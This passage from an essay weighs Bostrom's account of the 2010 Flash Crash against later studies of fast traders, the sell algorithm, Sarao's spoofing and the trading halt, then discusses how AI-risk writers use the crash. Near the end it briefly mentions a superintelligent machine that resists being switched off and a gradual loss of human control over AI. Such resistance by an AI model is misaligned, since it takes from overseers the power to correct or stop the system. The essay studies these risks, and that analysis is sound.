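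When the price was about to drop, the fast traders also sold to the last remaining bidders at the old price. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales in which a seller accepted a waiting bid, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop. This does little harm on a calm day, but in a working paper from May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that it makes a fall worse when prices are already moving in one direction. Shortly before the trading halt on 6 May, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

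The working paper is also the source of the much-repeated conclusion that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The 2017 article omits that statement from its abstract and conclusion, and draws no causal conclusions from its comparison of holdings and prices. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Laly, 2019) still credits the article with finding that these traders did not cause the crash. The difference matters because traders who behave as usual can still be among the causes if their usual behavior does harm in unusual conditions.

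The study is a limited check on Bostrom's account. It covers completed trades but not unfilled orders, so it cannot directly show whether fast traders withdrew their bids. It is also not independent of his main source, the regulators' 2010 report, which drew on an early version of the researchers' analysis. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

### Did the sell algorithm speed up?

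The second lesson holds only if the sell algorithm sold faster because volume had risen. It does seem to have sped up. By the regulators' figures, it sold about 2,700 contracts a minute in the 13 minutes before 2:45 and about 5,700 a minute in the roughly seven minutes after. These are averages, and the pace probably varied a good deal within each period, but they imply that much of the fastest selling came after the price had begun to recover, when it did less harm.

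Nanex, a market data company, went further and largely cleared the seller. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reported Nanex's claim that the fund's trades were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off". This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' count of 35,000 contracts sold before 2:45, unless the program sold most of them before the steepest part of the fall. Executives from Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange's parent company dismissed another Nanex claim, that traders had flooded the exchanges with orders, though the executives were defending their own markets.

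Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, also disputed the regulators' description of the program. He told The Trade, in *Mixed signals on 6 May*, that the algorithm "definitely takes price into consideration". ai-CIO, a publication for institutional investors, mentioned a price below which the program would not sell. If either is right, the instruction was less crude than the official report described.

Better evidence comes from the economist Albert Menkveld, who obtained the seller's trading data. Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013) quotes the conclusion of his working paper. Menkveld found that a volume target did drive the sales, but that the seller "did not follow it blindly" and timed some trades to benefit from brief price rises. None of the steep drops before the halt were directly caused by the seller's trades, but about 300 milliseconds after those trades, other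 traders sold heavily and the price fell sharply. He suggested, as one reading, that the crash came from the interaction of several traders and could not be blamed on one.

The type of order also matters. A seller can name a price and wait for a buyer, or immediately accept the best available bid. Orders of the second type use up the waiting bids and so push the price down directly. Nanex argued that the large seller never used them, but Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were of this type, as Kirilenko and colleagues note.

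All this makes the sell algorithm a weaker example of a program blindly following a bad assumption. The 9% rule may still have been at fault, because choosing good moments within a minute helps only a little if misleading volume has already set the amount to sell in that minute. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared the price drops in several historical crashes with predicted drops. They found that in 2010 prices fell somewhat further than predicted, and thought that overly rapid selling might have been one reason.

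Human supervision may have failed as well as the program's instructions. The Trade noted that the fund and its broker would normally both have had staff watching such a sale. The program did in 20 minutes what might usually take five hours, and The Trade asked why no trader had stepped in. Bostrom emphasizes what the professionals told the program beforehand. If somebody was watching and let it run, the sale also shows how little protection supervision can give, which fits his third lesson.

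*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), the published version of Menkveld's research, shifts attention to the arbitrageurs, whom Bostrom's box leaves out. Their trades normally let a seller in Chicago reach buyers in the stock market. On 6 May, that link broke about a minute before the halt, and the seller then had to rely on whoever was buying in Chicago.

Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the seller traded most of the 75,000 contracts after the link had broken, and that at the worst point, the cheapest E-Mini on offer cost over 1% less than buyers were bidding for the index fund. He and Menkveld estimated the seller's extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

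Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for the broken link's role "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the crash's true cause is still not understood. If they are right about the link, it is another example of the first lesson, because a connection between two markets failed while both kept trading. It also adds to the second lesson another assumption that normally holds, that a seller in one market can count on the buyers in the other.

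### The trader in London

In April 2015, British authorities arrested a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) then made public a complaint accusing him and his company of manipulating the E-Mini's price by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Bostrom could not have known about the case when he wrote the box.

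According to prosecutors, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four prices a little above the best offer, 2,400 in all. Other traders would see many sellers waiting and might lower their own prices, letting him buy cheaply. Sarao said he was only trying to throw off high-frequency traders who wanted to profit from his trades (Fortune, 2016). He pleaded guilty in November 2016, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the instability that led to the crash, according to Fortune's report on the conviction.

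The charges against Navinder Sarao originally carried up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention, after he helped the government identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. His conviction establishes that he spoofed the market, but not how much the spoofing contributed to the fall on 6 May.

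Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested that link in *The Flash Crash*, using a record of the orders waiting in the E-Mini market, timed to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell greatly outnumbered bids, and the excess was at prices some distance from the market price, where Sarao placed his orders. But several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash.

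They then used data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to test whether an excess of offers predicted a lower price five seconds later. By their largest estimate, 2,400 extra contracts at Sarao's usual distance lowered the price by about 0.00014%. The E-Mini fell by nearly 5% in the last few minutes before the halt, tens of thousands of times as much. The estimated effect was not much larger in a second model that followed it for two minutes.

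An average over mostly ordinary days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is already close to collapse. The estimate was statistically significant only when the day of the crash was in the sample. Aldrich and colleagues think this happened because Sarao was active on a day when prices fell for other reasons. They admit they cannot rule out that programs monitored distant offers and drove other traders away. They still judge it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and find the regulators' explanation, a large sale in an unsettled market, consistent with the data.

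The first lesson hardly changes whether or not Sarao's orders contributed to the crash, since the earlier account stands without them. If they did contribute, a single trader working from home helped move the whole US stock market with offers he did not want anyone to accept, which is an even more surprising effect from a small part of the system. Aldrich and colleagues also simulated a market with two fast traders and a third participant representing everyone else. The chance of a crash in the simulation depended on the ratio of fast traders to ordinary investors, which nobody could learn by examining any single trader or investor.

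### What ended the fall

The same study raises a doubt about the third lesson. Before the halt, orders on Nasdaq reacted to price changes in Chicago within seven or eight milliseconds. Aldrich and colleagues could find no reaction for about eight minutes after the halt. The largest gaps between the E-Mini and the index fund also appeared after the halt, while prices were generally rising. They concluded that the halt "may not have been fully beneficial".

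They proposed another possible cause for the recovery. Reports of trades in the index fund began to arrive late at almost the same time as the crash started, so traders who relied on them saw increasingly old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, as the rules required. Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who had stopped buying because they distrusted the data might have returned once they could tell which prices were old.

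This was a preliminary idea, and the draft acknowledges that the halt may have been needed for the data problem to clear. The order of events also gives the halt some support, since the E-Mini turned upward before the Dow did. Kirilenko and colleagues drew the opposite practical conclusion in their 2014 working paper, which recommends more use of short trading pauses and gives the five-second halt as an example.

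Bostrom's evidence for the third lesson is therefore weaker than it looked, because two things happened close together and either might have helped. His general point is weakened less, because the labels also followed a rule that people had made beforehand, so even this rival explanation does not involve anybody stepping in at the right moment.

### In place of the Terminator

Steve Grossi (2016) opens a review of *Superintelligence* on his website with a long quotation from the box. His main advice is to think of the Flash Crash instead of the Terminator when picturing what could go wrong with AI. He objects to the idea that a dangerous machine must intend harm, and describes the trading programs as boring algorithms for making a little money at a time.

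The image corrects that mistake well. Bostrom's superintelligence does not hate people either, and its goal may be as dull as making paperclips. But Grossi puts more weight on the crash than Bostrom does. He suggests that large numbers of simple AIs might be at least as dangerous as one superintelligence, whereas Bostrom calls the two threats fundamentally different. Grossi expects disaster to come when a program long considered stable meets a condition its programmer forgot. That describes the sell algorithm fairly well but leaves out a machine that plans ahead and resists being switched off, which is the subject of most of Bostrom's book.

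Grossi also leaves out the third lesson. He describes the programs as causing the trouble, but his list of lessons doesn't mention that an automatic halt may have helped to end it. A reader who relied only on this review to understand what the crash shows about AI risk could conclude that the remedy is less automation, which Bostrom does not argue.

The claim that nobody has to mean harm needs qualifying after the Sarao case, which had been public for a year when Grossi wrote. Sarao, at least, was deliberately deceiving others in the market that day. But there is no sign that he wanted a crash, and it would have been hard for him to foresee one, so it is still true that nobody needed to intend the outcome.

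The psychologist Gary Marcus has used flash crashes to argue that machines can do serious harm without being superintelligent. Bostrom could agree, since his own example involves no intelligent machine, but the two differ over what to worry about most. If harm depends mainly on how much control people give programs, then today's software already deserves the attention Bostrom wants to give a future system. The crash directly supports Marcus's claim, but it cannot show that superintelligence poses no further danger, because no program involved was capable enough to test that.

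Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), use the crash as a case study of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Research since 2014 supports this use of the example best. It rests on the first lesson, which Bostrom stated but developed comparatively little, and it holds whether or not the sell algorithm was foolish or the halt stopped the crash.

A 2025 paper on pathways to AI catastrophe makes a stronger claim than Bostrom's by treating the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. The years before 2010 partly fit that description, since firms handed more and more trading to programs and few people saw what those programs could do in combination. The crash on 6 May fits it badly, because it was sudden and most prices recovered within half an hour. People also kept the power to cancel trades and change the rules, and later did both,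 whereas a gradual loss of control would have eroded that power.
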